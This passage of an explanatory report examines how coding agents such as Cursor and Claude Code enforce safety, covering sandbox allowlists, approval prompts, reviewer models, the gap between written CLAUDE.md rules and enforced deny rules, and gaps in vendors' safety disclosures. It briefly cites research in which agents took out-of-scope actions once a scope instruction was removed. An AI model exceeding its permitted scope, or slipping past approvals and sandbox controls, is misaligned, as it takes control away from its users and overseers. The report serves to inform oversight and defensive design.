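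Cursor reproduced the behaviour and explained that the product makes two separate checks. It first decides whether a command may start, then uses the list to limit which sites the running command can reach. The agent had requested general network access without naming a site, which was more than the user's setting allowed, so the product asked for approval before consulting the list.

Cursor acknowledged that "the UX is confusing" and recorded the problem without giving a date for a fix. The confusion created no immediate danger because the product was stricter than the user expected, but the suggested workarounds could create some. One was to allow all network access inside the sandbox, which removes the protection the list provides. The other was to add the command to the user's allowlist, which is safer if the entry is narrow. Cursor introduced Auto-review two weeks after that version,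 so a reviewer model may now handle such requests.

As of November, Cursor's page on run modes is also inconsistent about whether the user must approve commands that run outside the sandbox in the default mode. It first says that commands needing more access than the sandbox allows go to the reviewer model. Further down, it says Cursor will "ask for your approval" when a command runs outside the sandbox. The first statement fits the rest of the page, which describes a prompt only when the agent wants to go ahead despite the reviewer's objection. The second may be left over from an older mode, or may apply only to Allowlist.

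The same page lists extra protections that can require approval before the agent deletes a file, changes one outside the workspace or uses the browser. It doesn't specify whether they are on by default, so a user can't tell from the page whether Cursor will ask for approval before it runs `rm`.

### Security rules that only the model reads

Developers add their own documentation in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's project instruction file. A rule there can look like a setting, but Claude Code doesn't enforce it like one. If a developer writes "never run `npm publish`" (the command that uploads a package to a public library), the model will probably comply, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee it. A deny rule for the command would block any matching request, whatever the model decided.

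*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many written security rules could become settings of this kind. Yan took CLAUDE.md files from 481 public repositories, found through a GitHub search on 14 August 2026, and picked out 4,661 passages containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not". A language model labelled 870 of them as security rules. It labelled 144 of these, or 16.6%, as having a matching control in Claude Code that a developer could use without writing code.

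Two security practitioners then independently labelled 180 of the passages without seeing the model's answers. The model had found every match they accepted, but about two-thirds of the matches it reported were wrong. Yan estimates that 4.4% of the security rules had a match (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%) under the strictest standard, which required a control to cover the whole rule. One practitioner's looser reading gave 14.3%.

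Most rules had no matching permission rule because they depended on something a permission rule can't check. "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, but a permission rule can check only the command or the file's location. "Run `npm publish` only when cutting a release" depends on the reason for the command. "Commit and push only when asked" does have a match, because Claude Code can prompt the user each time the agent tries to use those Git commands.

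The strict figure probably understates how much protection is available. A developer could block `npm publish` altogether and run it by hand for each release. Yan doesn't count this as a match because it also blocks legitimate uses, but many teams might accept the inconvenience.

The file doesn't show which rules are enforced by a control, and the wording of a rule is little help. By the model's count, 23% of rules beginning with "never" had a matching control, compared with 19% for "do not" and 25% for "always", and the margins of error overlap. Yan suggests that agents should mark each rule as enforced or advisory. A developer who wrongly believed that writing "never" blocked an action would then find out before an agent took that action.

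These percentages describe what Claude Code offers, not how often agents break rules, since Yan didn't run any agents. Some projects may enforce their rules in other ways, such as scanning for passwords before each commit. The keyword search also missed about a third of the security rules in 50 files that a practitioner read in full. Most of the repositories were small, and 58% had no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. In a separate published collection, the model still found matches for only 25.1% of rules.

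Written instructions are still useful. Yan cites earlier research in which deleting one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. In auto mode, Claude Code's reviewer also receives CLAUDE.md, so it may catch a violation that the agent's own model allows. But the reviewer is another model interpreting the same instructions, and it can make mistakes too.

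An instruction also has no effect if Claude Code never loads it. Many projects keep their instructions in AGENTS.md, a similar file that several agents can read. Soldani explains that since version 2.1.277, Claude Code has read this file by default only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md. A developer who adds a CLAUDE.local.md for personal preferences therefore stops Claude Code from reading the team's AGENTS.md, including any security rules in it, and gets no warning.

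### What 30 agent products disclose about safety

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) provides the broadest evidence on documentation. It examines 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications with tools, five browser agents and 13 products for automating business tasks. These include Claude Code, ChatGPT's agent mode and Perplexity's Comet. The index covers only agents that can do general work, so it leaves out GitHub Copilot, which the researchers considered too narrowly focused on coding.

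For each agent, the researchers looked for 45 pieces of public information, such as its price, its approval requirements and its safety tests. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were concentrated in safety, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty. If those 135 are part of the 227, about 8% of the non-safety entries were empty. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls safety disclosure "dangerously lagging".

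Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents. They often release a system card, a report on how they tested a model, but tests of a model alone don't show what happens once it has tools, stored logins and particular defaults. The lack of agent evaluations matters most when the user has little chance to intervene. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, browser agents operate at the top two of five levels of autonomy, where the user mainly approves or observes the agent's work.

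An empty entry means the researchers found no public information, so a company may have run safety tests without publishing them. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries. About 23% responded, only four with substantive comments. The researchers didn't test the agents' behaviour, so they couldn't determine whether the published information was accurate.

The index doesn't measure how well a vendor documents its settings. A company can explain a default in detail without publishing evidence that it works, or publish a safety test without stating which settings it used. The index also predates the error rates that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 for their coding agents' reviewer models, so it doesn't reflect what they disclose now.
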